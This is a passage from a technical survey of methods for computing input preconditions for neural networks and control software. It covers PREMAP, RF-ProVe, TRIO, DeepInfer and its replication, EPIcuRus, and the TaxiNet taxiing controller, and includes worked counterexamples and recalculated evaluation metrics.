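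These percentages are less certain than the polytopes because the published procedure estimates volumes by sampling before comparing them with the threshold. For the last two tasks, the reported share was exactly 90.0%, so a small sampling error could change whether the threshold is met. Björklund and colleagues therefore add confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide on most of their tasks with 2,000 samples for each part.

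### Learning boxes with randomised trees

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, first published in late 2025, give up proof to get fewer and simpler pieces. Their method, RF-ProVe, treats the network as a black box:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the region, and label each by whether the network gives the required output.
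2. Learn many shallow decision trees, each from a different random resample of these inputs. Each path through a tree describes a box.
3. Keep the boxes in which every example has the required output.
4. Test each of these boxes on fresh random inputs, unless it already contains enough examples. Discard it if any test input gives a different output.
5. Combine the remaining boxes from all the trees, and stop once they reach the target coverage.

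The trees only generate candidate boxes and don't vote as they would in an ordinary random forest. Randomising the trees makes the candidates more varied. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes an earlier method that used a single tree and tended to split the preimage into many small boxes.

The fresh samples address the weakness of Prophecy's rules, which can have no exceptions in the data purely by chance. Suppose that less than a share R of a box gives the required output. The chance that n random inputs from the box all give it is then less than $R^n$. To keep this chance below δ, the method needs

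$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

Marzari and colleagues set R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which requires 1,379 samples per box. For the two hardest tasks, the test reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong from between 3% and 4% to 0.3%.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Volume that is wrong | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| | single tree | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
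| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| | single tree | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

### What the probabilistic guarantee leaves open

A box that passes the test can still contain inputs that break the postcondition, so it can't serve as a sound precondition in an assume-guarantee proof, which allows no exceptions. The method also doesn't show where these inputs are, and they might lie in the part of the box where the system spends most of its time.

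The 99.9% confidence also applies to each box separately. A forest of 2,000 trees can produce 32,000 boxes, and if all of them were slightly below the required purity, about 32 would pass. Reaching 99.9% confidence for all the boxes together would take about 3,450 samples per box, which is feasible. A box that skips the fresh test because it already contains enough examples has weaker support, since it was selected for having no exceptions among those same examples.

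Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage, but it can't explain their results because it assumes enough training samples to fill every small cell of the input space. With five questions per tree, a cell is 1/32 of the range in each dimension, so eight inputs give $32^8$, or about a trillion, cells. The theorem would need more than $10^{15}$ samples, and they used 20,000. They measured the 90% coverage on random test points, which is good evidence for this network but doesn't guarantee similar coverage for other networks.

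Someone who needs a proof could pass the 136 boxes to a verifier one at a time and shrink or discard any that contain a counterexample. Each check would involve only eight inputs and 512 neurons. Marzari and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to train safety certificates, which are networks that mark the states from which a controller will stay safe. During training, the program uses randomised trees to search for regions where the certificate marks an unsafe state as safe, or marks a state as safe although the next state falls outside the marked set. It samples states from these regions, checks each one exactly, and trains further on the real errors. The method's errors do little harm here, because a region that contains correctly marked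 states only wastes some samples, and an ordinary verifier must still prove the finished certificate. Compared with training on individual counterexamples, the method shortened certification on all the benchmarks and generally produced larger certified regions.

### When volume misleads

All these coverage figures weight every part of the region equally, but real inputs aren't spread evenly across it. In the moon-landing experiments, both leg sensors register contact with the ground throughout the region, while the height ranges from the level of the landing pad to well above it. Much of the region therefore describes situations that would rarely or never occur, so a precondition could cover 75% of it and still miss most realistic landings.

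The problem gets much worse with more inputs. PREMAP covers the entire region in which each pixel of an MNIST image changes by up to 0.06. Raising the limit to 0.07 multiplies the volume by $(7/6)^{784}$, or about $10^{52}$. A precondition containing every image within 0.06 and no others would therefore have almost no coverage at 0.07, while another could have 75% coverage and exclude all of those images.

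Full coverage by volume also does not rule out exceptions. For one MNIST region, the verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after more than four minutes, while PREMAP covered 100% of the region with two polytopes in three seconds. The 100% is an estimate from random samples, and in 784 dimensions the polytopes could miss a part of the region that contains a counterexample but is far too small for random sampling to find.

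Björklund and colleagues let users give more weight to likely inputs. The program still draws its samples evenly, so this works only if enough of them fall where the weight is. They check this with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of each sample. If all weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of samples, and if one sample has nearly all the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1. In a test on income predictions, the effective size was between 4% and 7% of the number of samples even with only three to five inputs. Random arrays of pixels almost never look like digits, so weighting by realism would leave almost no usable samples for whole images.

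In the same test, Björklund and colleagues conclude that a network violates a fairness limit, under which the shares of men and women it predicts to have a high income may differ by at most 15 percentage points. But their average bounds on these shares are 51.1–53.2% for women and 66.9–68.5% for men. The gap is therefore between 13.7 and 17.4 points, which is too imprecise to show whether the network violates the limit.

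Geng and colleagues report the share of test images that satisfy a condition. This measure avoids these problems, but it depends on whether the test images resemble the ones the system will encounter.

### Reading hundreds of pieces

PREMAP's answer for the aircraft-formation task is sound but too large to review by hand. The postcondition involves six comparisons between outputs, so each polytope can have six slanted sides in addition to its limits on the eight inputs. The 1,002 polytopes can therefore have about 6,000 slanted sides in total, each defined by an inequality with up to eight coefficients. The polytopes also depend on where the program happened to split, so the difference between neighbouring ones may mean nothing to an engineer.

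RF-ProVe's boxes are easier to inspect. A tree of depth at most five produces boxes with at most five limits each, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance, so the 136 boxes contain at most 680 limits, all on named inputs. That is still a lot to read, especially since the boxes can overlap, but an engineer could start with the largest. For VCAS, 15 boxes covered 90.5% of the preimage, and one person could reasonably check that many.

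This advantage disappears when the inputs are pixels. Marzari and colleagues left out image datasets partly because a range of pixel values has no clear meaning for safety. They also expected images to be too hard for the methods they were comparing against.

### Designing a network around its preimage

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, avoid the hard computation by changing the network. Their predictor, TRIO, consists of Q components, each with its own centre in the input space. A component's value depends only on a stretched distance $d_r(x)$ from its centre, and the predictor returns the lowest value:

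$$F(x) = \min_{r=1,\dots,Q}\left[\beta_r + \phi_r(d_r(x))\right]$$

The constant $\beta_r$ is the component's value at its centre, and $\phi_r$ is a function that increases with distance and can be a neural network. The output meets a required upper bound g exactly when at least one component is at most g, which means that x lies within a certain distance of that component's centre. The points within that distance form an ellipsoid, so the preimage is a union of at most Q ellipsoids. Computing it only requires finding the radius of each one.

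On a test function with two inputs, TRIO computed the exact preimage in 0.01 seconds. PREMAP2, run on an ordinary network trained on the same function, covered 80% of the preimage after 228 seconds, and doubling its budget from 1,024 to 2,048 had brought no further gain. TRIO's preimage is exact only for the function TRIO has learned, and the overlap between that preimage and the true function's was 96%.

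TRIO can't analyse an existing network, so an engineer would have to replace it with a new predictor. TRIO also has a single output and handles only upper limits on it, whereas a classifier compares several scores. It may need many more components as the number of inputs grows. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that the error can shrink in proportion to $Q^{-1/d}$ for Q components and d inputs. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many components with two inputs, and 256 times as many with eight.

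## Working backwards through the layers of tabular classifiers

PREMAP works backwards from the required output, and its results are sound because it bounds what each layer can do. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) describes DeepInfer, a tool that also works backwards but inverts each layer instead of bounding it. DeepInfer produces a limit for each input, such as a minimum age or blood pressure. These limits are very easy to read, but they don't guarantee the postcondition. DeepInfer uses them only to predict whether the network's answer is right, and there is little evidence that it does this well.

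### Inverting one layer

A layer with no activation function computes y = Wx + b, where the matrix W contains the weights and b contains the added constants, called biases. If the postcondition is y ≥ n, DeepInfer's linear rule gives the precondition

$$x \ge \gamma n - b, \qquad \gamma = (W^T W)^{-1} W^T$$

This is a lower limit on each of the layer's inputs. If the postcondition has ≤ instead, the rule gives upper limits. These limits become the postcondition for the previous layer, and the process repeats until it reaches the network's inputs.

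For a ReLU layer, the rule adds a second condition, x ≥ −γb. For a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, the rule replaces n with ln(n/(1 − n)), the input at which the sigmoid equals n.

The matrix γ is a pseudo-inverse of W. An ordinary inverse recovers a layer's input from its output, but it exists only if W is square and no two inputs give the same output. The formula above extends this to some layers with more outputs than inputs, by finding the input whose output is closest to the target. It fails if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, because $W^T W$ then has no inverse. In the paper's example, a network with eight inputs and layers of 12, 8 and 1 neurons, the formula can work for the first layer but not for the other two.

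The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse also works for these layers. When many inputs give the target output, it returns the one closest to zero. The rest of this section assumes that γ is this pseudo-inverse.

### A counterexample to the linear rule

Consider a single neuron that computes $y = x_1 - x_2$, with the postcondition y ≥ 1. Here W = (1, −1), and its pseudo-inverse has the entries 0.5 and −0.5. The rule therefore gives

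$$x_1 \ge 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad x_2 \ge -0.5$$

The input (0.5, 5) satisfies both limits, but y is −4.5, so the precondition isn't sound. It isn't necessary either, since (0, −5) breaks the first limit and gives y = 5.

The second inequality points the wrong way. The pseudo-inverse correctly finds that the input (0.5, −0.5) gives y = 1. Raising $x_1$ from there raises y, but raising $x_2$ lowers it, because $x_2$ has a negative weight. A lower limit on $x_2$ therefore allows the changes that break the postcondition. On any disc centred on (0.5, −0.5), half of the area that satisfies the rule's limits violates the postcondition, and the other half covers only a quarter of the preimage.

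Reversing the inequality for $x_2$ gives $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2 \le -0.5$. This is sound, because $x_1 - x_2$ is then at least 1, and it covers half of the preimage on the same disc. But it still isn't the weakest precondition, $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$, which separate limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot express.

Reversing inequalities also can't fix the rule for layers with several outputs. Suppose that $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ must both be at least 1. The weight matrix now has an ordinary inverse, and the rule gives $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_2 \ge 0$. The input (1, 5) satisfies these limits, but $x_1 - x_2$ is −4. Because $x_2$ has a negative weight in one output and a positive weight in the other, neither direction of its inequality guarantees both conditions.

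### The bias and the other rules

The rule also handles the bias incorrectly. Suppose y = 2x + 4 must be at least 10. Subtracting the bias and then multiplying by the inverse of the weight gives the correct lower bound on x, 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3. DeepInfer's rule multiplies first and then subtracts, which gives 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, but an input of 1 produces an output of only 6.

This subtraction is undefined in most layers because γn has one entry for each input of the layer, while b has one for each output. For the second layer of the example network, the rule would subtract a vector of 8 numbers from one of 12, and for the first layer, a vector of 12 from one of 8. The source code supplied with ICSE's *Artifact for the Paper "Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models"* (2024) runs on networks with layers like these, so it can't follow the printed rule literally.

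The ReLU rule can be too strict. For a neuron that computes ReLU(x), the postcondition "at most 1" holds whenever x ≤ 1, but the rule also requires x ≤ 0, so it needlessly excludes every input between 0 and 1. The rule for tanh, an activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, takes the logarithm of (n − 1)/(n + 1). This fraction is negative for every n in that range, so the logarithm is undefined for every value the neuron can produce.

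Even if the rules were sound, these limits would not be a test of correctness. Ahmed and colleagues use "the output is at least 0.95" as the postcondition. In a diabetes classifier with a single sigmoid output, where a value near 1 means "diabetes", the weakest precondition would describe the patients for whom the network confidently predicts diabetes. A healthy patient whom the network classifies correctly would violate it, because the output would be closer to 0.

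### From limits to a verdict

DeepInfer turns the limits into a prediction about the network's answer as follows:

1. Compare each example in a validation set with the limits, and count how often each feature violates its limit.
2. Average these counts over the features. The result is the threshold V.
3. Count the violations in the new data in the same way. Let L be the number of features with more than V violations, and M the number with V or fewer.
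4. Label the network's answer "correct" if no feature exceeds the threshold or if L < V < M. Label it "incorrect" if M < V < L, and "uncertain" if all three are equal.

This is a statistical predictor, so it doesn't need sound limits. An incorrect limit could still be useful if the network tends to be wrong on inputs outside it. But the procedure doesn't ensure this, because the threshold depends only on how often the validation data violate the limits, not on which of the network's answers are wrong. The Prophecy rules of Gopinath and colleagues, by contrast, come from examples labelled as right or wrong.

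The published steps don't quite make sense for a single patient. On one diabetes model, 153 test patients violated the limits 192 times, an average of 24 times per feature. One patient can violate each limit at most once, so no feature would exceed a threshold of that size. Step 4 also compares L and M, which are numbers of features, with V, which is an average number of violations. The code does label individual patients, so it presumably scales the threshold somehow.

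### The original evaluation

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks for four tabular datasets and compared it with SelfChecker, an earlier tool. SelfChecker estimates how the training examples of each class are distributed in each layer, then finds the class that best fits a new input at that layer. SelfChecker raises an alarm if this class differs from the network's answer in most of the selected layers.

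In the main result, DeepInfer had a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84 on "higher accuracy models", compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. Recall here is the share of the network's right answers that DeepInfer labels "correct", and F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. An "uncertain" label counts as "incorrect".

These measures reward a tool for trusting the network. On the first diabetes model, DeepInfer accepted 118 of 119 right answers, for a recall of 0.99, but it also accepted 33 of 34 wrong ones. A tool that accepted every answer would have a recall of 1.00 and about the same F1, 0.87, without doing anything useful. The averages over all 29 networks, calculated from the published counts, are no more encouraging:

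| Dataset | Networks | Features | DeepInfer's recall | DeepInfer's F1 | F1 if every answer is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| House prices | 4 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bank customers | 12 | 28 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| German credit | 9 | 22 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| All | 29 | | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The comparison with SelfChecker is not very informative, because SelfChecker was designed for image classifiers with many layers. It crashed on five of the 29 networks and accepted no answers on another fifteen. DeepInfer was about three times faster, taking between 0.7 and 3.5 seconds per test set on average.

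Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong answers. Their counts for the 29 networks give nearly the same figure, 0.89, but most of that correlation comes from differences in dataset size. The bank data have 2,116 test customers with 28 features each, so they produce many more violations and errors than the other datasets. Among the twelve bank networks alone, the correlation is −0.38. With so few networks, that is weak evidence that violations go with fewer errors, but it doesn't support the claim that they go with more.

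Some of the published numbers also contradict each other. The paper gives the first bank network's accuracy as 81%, but counts only 1,072 right answers out of 2,116, which is 51%. In one table, DeepInfer labels 37 of the fourth diabetes network's answers "correct" and 116 "incorrect", but in another it accepts all 153. The network gave 111 right answers, so the first table implies a recall of at most 33%, while the second, which is the source of the headline recall, gives 100%.

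### The replication study

Later in 2024, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues replicated DeepInfer and SelfChecker in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, published at ISSTA, a software testing conference. They also tested how well Prophecy, which two of them had helped create, predicted wrong answers.

The replicators reproduced DeepInfer's verdicts for the diabetes and house-price networks, including the 37 and 116 above, but not those for the bank-customer and German-credit networks. Some of the original scripts left out a branch of the code, and others read precomputed values from a file. DeepInfer's developers said they used the file because results varied between runs, but the replicators saw no variation. They also could not reliably reproduce the table behind the headline recall. Its counts of right and wrong answers seemed to be reversed, two of the network files had swapped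 names, and some scripts were missing.

SelfChecker's results on CIFAR-10 did replicate, with minor differences. It flagged 64% of the network's wrong answers and only 3% of its right ones.

Neither tool ran on the other's type of data without changes. The replicators modified SelfChecker's density estimates to make it work on tables. To run DeepInfer on images, they stopped its backward computation at an inner layer and skipped the layers it couldn't handle, so the resulting limits applied to hidden neurons instead of pixels.

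They then compared the three tools using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than chance, and −1 for predictions that are always wrong:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A positive here is a wrong answer by the network. TP counts the wrong answers the tool flags, and FP counts the right answers it flags. TN counts the right answers it accepts, and FN counts the wrong answers it accepts. Accepting every answer raises a tool's recall but not its MCC.

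On tabular data, Pinconschi and colleagues report that DeepInfer performed best, with an average MCC of 0.41, compared with 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy.

### An apparent error in the comparison

The counts behind this conclusion are inconsistent. The first bank network gives 856 right answers and 202 wrong ones on the new test data. Every wrong answer is either flagged (TP) or accepted (FN), so TP and FN should add up to 202. In the published results for DeepInfer, TP is 597 and FN is 51, for a total of 648.

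Swapping TP and FP fixes the totals for this network and for every other network in the DeepInfer and Prophecy results. The swap also fits the cases where DeepInfer accepts every answer, because TP and FP are then both zero. Almost certainly, the two columns were exchanged before the MCC was calculated. Recalculating it changes the comparison:

| Data | Tool | Published MCC | MCC after the swap |
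|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, average of 29 networks | DeepInfer | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| | Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepInfer, from an inner layer | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| | Prophecy | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| | Prophecy, balanced training data | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| | SelfChecker | 0.68 | 0.68 (no swap needed) |

On tabular data, DeepInfer's verdicts now look no better than chance. It flagged 71% of the first bank network's answers, and 20% of those were wrong, compared with 16% of the answers it accepted. On the credit data, its average MCC was −0.15, so it tended to flag right answers more often than wrong ones.

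On CIFAR-10, the limits do contain some information. DeepInfer flagged 76% of the wrong answers, but also 49% of the right ones, so SelfChecker was far more useful there. SelfChecker's tabular average has a different problem, which a swap can't fix. Its results are calculated as if every bank network gave 538 wrong answers, although ten of the twelve gave only about 200.

Prophecy benefits most from the correction, so the original mistake is unlikely to have come from favouring the replicators' own tool. But its result of 0.21 is still weak, and part of it may come from networks that barely work. All nine credit networks classified exactly 67 of 100 applicants correctly, probably because each gives every applicant the same answer. Predicting the errors of such a network means working out which applicants belong to the other class, which a better classifier would do directly. The replicators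 also didn't know which examples the networks had been trained on, so their test data may overlap with the training data.

Neither study compared the tools with the network's own confidence, such as how far a sigmoid output is from 0.5. Both dismissed such scores as unreliable, citing earlier research. But the scores take almost no computation, and we can't assume that a tool with an MCC near zero does better.

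The dissertation *Design by contract for deep learning APIs and models* (Ahmed, 2024) repeats the claim that DeepInfer significantly outperforms SelfChecker. It also adds a technique that infers a network's assumptions about its input features and uses them to rank the features by importance, so that developers can remove the least important ones. This ranking wouldn't need sound limits either, but it could misjudge features with negative weights if it relies on the same backward rules.

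## Mining assumptions on input signals with learning and model checking

DeepInfer's limits on inputs are easy to read but don't guarantee that the property holds. EPIcuRus, which Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues introduced in *Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning* (2020), also learns readable conditions on inputs, but it checks each one with a verifier. The same group extended the tool in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021). EPIcuRus is built for control software whose inputs are signals, meaning values that change over time. It found a provable condition for almost every requirement that its verifier could handle, but the verifier could not handle the one neural network in the benchmark.

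### Requirements on signals

EPIcuRus works on models in Simulink, a graphical language in which engineers draw programs as connected blocks and simulate them. One example is the autopilot of a De Havilland Beaver aircraft, which must reach the desired altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. It fails if the pilot gives the engines too little power. The requirement was only meant to hold with enough throttle, so this failure isn't a fault in the autopilot. Gaaloul and colleagues call a condition like "enough throttle" an environment assumption, although it restricts the component's inputs, not the weather or the light.

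A signal can take infinitely many shapes, so the tool describes each one by its values at a few evenly spaced times, called control points. It connects these values with lines or steps. With three control points over 1,000 seconds, the tool describes the throttle signal by its values at 0, 500 and 1,000 seconds.

Each requirement is also used to score tests, as Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink Models*. For example, if an error must always stay at or below 0.01, the score at each moment is 0.01 minus the error, and the test's score is the lowest of these. A negative score means the test violated the requirement, and a score just above zero means it nearly did.

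### Test, learn, check

The tool works as follows:

1. Ask a model checker, a verifier for systems that run over time, whether the requirement holds for every input or fails for every input. In either case there is no assumption to find.
2. Generate test signals, simulate the component on each, and label it "pass" or "fail".
3. Learn a candidate assumption from the labelled tests.
4. Ask the model checker whether the requirement holds for every input that satisfies the candidate. If it doesn't confirm this, go back to step 2 and add tests.

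The data for learning come from simulation because it is faster than model checking. On one satellite component, Gaaloul and colleagues needed 0.9 seconds for a simulation and 21 seconds for a model-checking run.

The 2020 version learns a decision tree over the control points. Each path that ends in only passing tests gives a set of ranges, and the assumption allows any input that fits one of these sets. For the autopilot, one path requires a throttle between 0.44 and 0.57 and a pitch wheel setting of at least 5. The lower throttle limit matches what pilots are told to do, but the upper limit may be an accident of the data.

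To choose new tests, the tool learns a second tree that predicts the score. It takes the two groups of tests whose average scores are closest to zero, one above and one below, and moves their most influential control points to values near the tree's thresholds. This concentrates the new tests where passes turn into failures, which is where a candidate is most likely to be wrong.

This choice does not use the checker's counterexamples. A failed check only starts another round, and the 2021 paper leaves using them to future work. This looks like a missed opportunity, because adding each counterexample as a failing test would stop the learner from repeating the same mistake.

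### What the checker's answer guarantees

The model checker is QVtrace, a commercial tool for Simulink. It returns one of four results: no violation exists, no violation exists within the first k time steps, violations were found, or the check was inconclusive. EPIcuRus treats the first two as proof that an assumption is sound, but the second covers only a limited period. A limited period can be enough for a component that reacts quickly, such as the satellite component, which runs eight times a second and whose engineers consider one second sufficient. It would not be enough to support a claim about an entire flight.

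The proof also applies to the Simulink model, not the finished software. For the satellite component, the researchers first had to replace 19 blocks that QVtrace couldn't process. Testing found no differences between the old and new blocks, but it can't prove that there are none.

How many models QVtrace can handle matters even more. The 2020 study started from 92 requirements on eleven models from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin:

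| Result of the first check | Requirements |
|---|---|
| QVtrace does not support the model | 16 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Holds for every input | 46 |
| Fails for every input | 1 |
| Needs an assumption | 18, on four models |

The autopilot is not one of the four models. Nejati and colleagues report that QVtrace couldn't verify the autopilot because of the model's complex features, so EPIcuRus can learn the assumption in the paper's main example but can't prove it.

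### The neural network in the benchmark

One of the eleven models is a neural network. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a predictor with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers. QVtrace could load it but proved neither of its two requirements, even for a limited number of steps. Nejati and colleagues also searched for violations by testing and found none.

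EPIcuRus therefore learned no assumption for the network, because a decision tree has no failing tests to separate from passing ones when every test passes. The requirements may hold for all inputs and need no assumption, or they may fail in a region that the tests missed.

A network with two inputs is small by current standards. In the 2026 verification competition, the winner settled every instance for safety certificates with up to six inputs. QVtrace's failure is therefore weak evidence that such networks are hard to verify. But using a neural network verifier would require extracting the network from its Simulink model and restating the requirements, which concern signals over 100 seconds, in a form the verifier accepts.

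### Why ranges can't express a sum

Decision trees compare one signal at a time with a constant. Suppose a component has two constant inputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, each between 0 and 1, and meets its requirement exactly when $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. The weakest precondition is a triangle that covers half of the square of possible inputs. A pair of ranges describes a rectangle, and the largest rectangle inside the triangle, where both inputs are at most 0.5, covers only half of the triangle.

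Adding rectangles increases coverage slowly. The best n rectangles cover n/(n + 1) of the weakest precondition, so 90% coverage takes nine rectangles and 99% takes 99. A single set of ranges also covers a smaller share as the number of signals grows. If m signals must add up to at most 1, it covers at most $m!/m^m$ of the weakest precondition, which is 22% for three signals and 4% for five.

The 2021 version can learn the sum directly because it uses genetic programming. It starts with 500 random formulas, which can add, subtract, multiply and divide signals. It then repeatedly favours the formulas with the best scores, swaps parts between them, and replaces some parts at random. The score is

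$$s + \lfloor s \rfloor \cdot c$$

Here $s$ is the share of passing tests among those that satisfy the formula, $c$ is the share of all tests that satisfy it, and $\lfloor s \rfloor$ is 1 if $s$ is 1 and 0 otherwise. With 300 tests, a formula satisfied by 99 passing tests and one failing test scores 0.99, while one satisfied by only three tests, all passing, scores 1.01. A formula that only passing tests satisfy therefore always scores higher than one that some failing test satisfies. Among formulas that only passing tests satisfy, the one satisfied by the most tests scores highest.

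This leads to assumptions that are almost sound. In the example, any limit on the sum between the highest passing test and the lowest failing test gets the same score, although part of that gap lies above 1. The same thing happened on a controller for two water tanks, where one run returned the unsound assumption that an input called t1h is at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065. With limits of 0.58 and 2, it would be sound. Lowering the first limit by 1% would have been enough, so adding a small safety margin before each check might help.

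### How often the loop succeeds

In the 2020 study, a run with a one-hour limit found a proved assumption for about 78% of the 18 requirements when tests focused on the boundary, and for 65% when they were uniformly random. Across 50 runs, every requirement had a proved assumption at least once. The assumptions had 5.4 conditions on average, so they are easy to read. The paper's introduction reports that focusing on the boundary gave 13% more valid assumptions in 65% less time, but these figures come from different experiments, and the 65% time saving came with only 6–8% more valid assumptions.

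The 2021 study added the satellite component, bringing the total to twelve models and 94 requirements, of which 19 needed an assumption. The researchers varied the number of control points, which gave 32 combinations, and ran each learner 100 times on each combination for an hour. They also tested a learner that generates random formulas without evolving them. The success rates below are calculated from the counts for each combination and differ slightly from the paper's totals.

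| | Decision trees | Random formulas | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations solved at least once | 26 | 22 | 31 |
| Runs that found a proved assumption | 46% | 47% | 47% |
| – with one control point | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| – with two | 50% | 34% | 31% |
| – with three | 9% | 18% | 19% |
| Average share of inputs that satisfy it | 30% | 42% | 50% |

Genetic programming solved the most combinations, but it solved three of them in only one or two of 100 runs. An engineer with a similar problem might need days of computing, although the runs can be done in parallel.

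The last row, which Gaaloul and colleagues call "coverage", is support measured on an even grid of inputs. Nobody knows how much of the grid meets each requirement, so the true coverage could be much higher. The averages include only successful runs. The water tanks account for 49% of genetic programming's successes but only 35% of decision trees', so some of the 20-point difference may come from the mix of problems.

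Random formulas did better than trees on this measure even without evolution, so much of the improvement probably comes from using more expressive formulas. Evolution seems to matter most on the hardest combinations.

### The attitude controller of a microsatellite

LuxSpace built ESAIL, a small satellite for maritime services. QVtrace can't load the satellite's full Simulink model, which has 2,817 blocks, so the researchers studied the attitude controller. This controller keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction and receives 27 input signals. When the pointing error is below 0.001, it must command almost no torque around one axis. The controller fails this requirement when analysed alone, because its inputs can then take values that may never occur in the satellite.

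Two of the researchers worked with the engineers to derive the correct assumption by hand. It keeps an expression with ten terms between −1 and 1. Two terms dominate, so it is approximately

$$-1 \le 783\,\omega_x - 333\,\omega_y \le 1$$

where $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the satellite's estimated speeds of rotation around two axes. In the experiments, both speeds lie between 0 and 0.005, and about 43% of all pairs satisfy this condition. The best pair of ranges would cover only about a third of those.

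The researchers first configured EPIcuRus to find broad assumptions and gave each run five hours. QVtrace was inconclusive on all 100 results, as it was on the engineers' own assumption. The formulas usually included the two dominant terms. But where the $\omega_x$ term appeared in the lower limit, its coefficient differed from the correct value of 783 by 679 on average. Gaaloul and colleagues consider the coefficient close enough because its order of magnitude is right, but leaving the term out would have been only slightly worse. Engineers can use these formulas to see which signals matter, but the formulas are unreliable for finding safe values.

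Next, the researchers limited the search to simpler formulas and one hour per run. QVtrace proved 16 of the 100 results, about one for every six hours of computing. All 16 require the speeds or their sum to be low, and QVtrace confirmed that each implies the engineers' assumption.

The engineers said that these assumptions were broad enough, but the paper doesn't report how much they cover. A preprint of the 2021 paper gives the example $\omega_x + \omega_y \le 0.0011$. About 2% of all pairs of speeds satisfy it, or 6% of those that the engineers' assumption allows. (The preprint says that QVtrace also proved a limit of 0.0025 on the sum of three speeds. But if $\omega_x$ is 0.0025 and the other speeds are zero, the engineers' expression is 1.96. Either the number is a misprint or their assumption isn't the weakest.)

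Deriving the assumption by hand exposed errors in the satellite's design documents, which the engineers then fixed. The assumption is easier to monitor than a limit on a vision network's error because it involves only signals that the controller already receives.

### When a component is too large to check

Search-based testing can replace the model checker for any component that engineers can simulate. Nejati and colleagues use hill climbing, a simple version that starts from a random input and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping each one that lowers the score. It stops when it finds a violation or after 150 changes. Restricting the search to inputs that satisfy a candidate assumption could refute that assumption but not prove it, and Gaaloul and colleagues plan to try this.

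Random sampling gives a weaker but measurable guarantee. The test that RF-ProVe applies to its boxes could show, with high confidence, that nearly all of the allowed inputs meet the requirement. For signals, this guarantee covers only the shapes in the sample, so if every test signal has three control points, it doesn't cover a signal that oscillates quickly.

Other methods express assumptions in signal temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the throttle stays above 0.44 for the first ten seconds". *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) tries formulas with blanks for the numbers, fills in the blanks with decision trees, and uses counterexamples to guide the search. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) learns formulas from labelled recordings and needs no model of the system, so it could suit a learned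 component that no verifier can handle, but the formulas would come without a proof. For vision networks, the closest counterpart is a search over light and fog, which a later section describes.

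## What a taxiing aircraft's controller requires of its vision network

Pixel values are much harder to interpret than the signals in EPIcuRus's assumptions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues put the condition on the vision network's output instead. Without analysing the network, they compute which estimates a controller can receive without steering an aircraft off a taxiway. The resulting condition is short, readable and exact for their model of the aircraft, although that model is very simple.

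### TaxiNet and its two safety requirements

TaxiNet, the vision network from the study of scene features, is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It has 24 layers, five of them convolutional, and takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels. A controller steers using the network's estimates of distance and heading, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

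The researchers' industrial partner supplied two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

TaxiNet's estimates are often wrong. In a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested it on 11,108 images from the partner. The average error was 1.2 metres for distance and 7.9 degrees for heading. When the researchers divided distance into five intervals and heading into three, TaxiNet chose the right distance interval for 62% of the images and the right heading interval for 70%.

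### Leaving the network out

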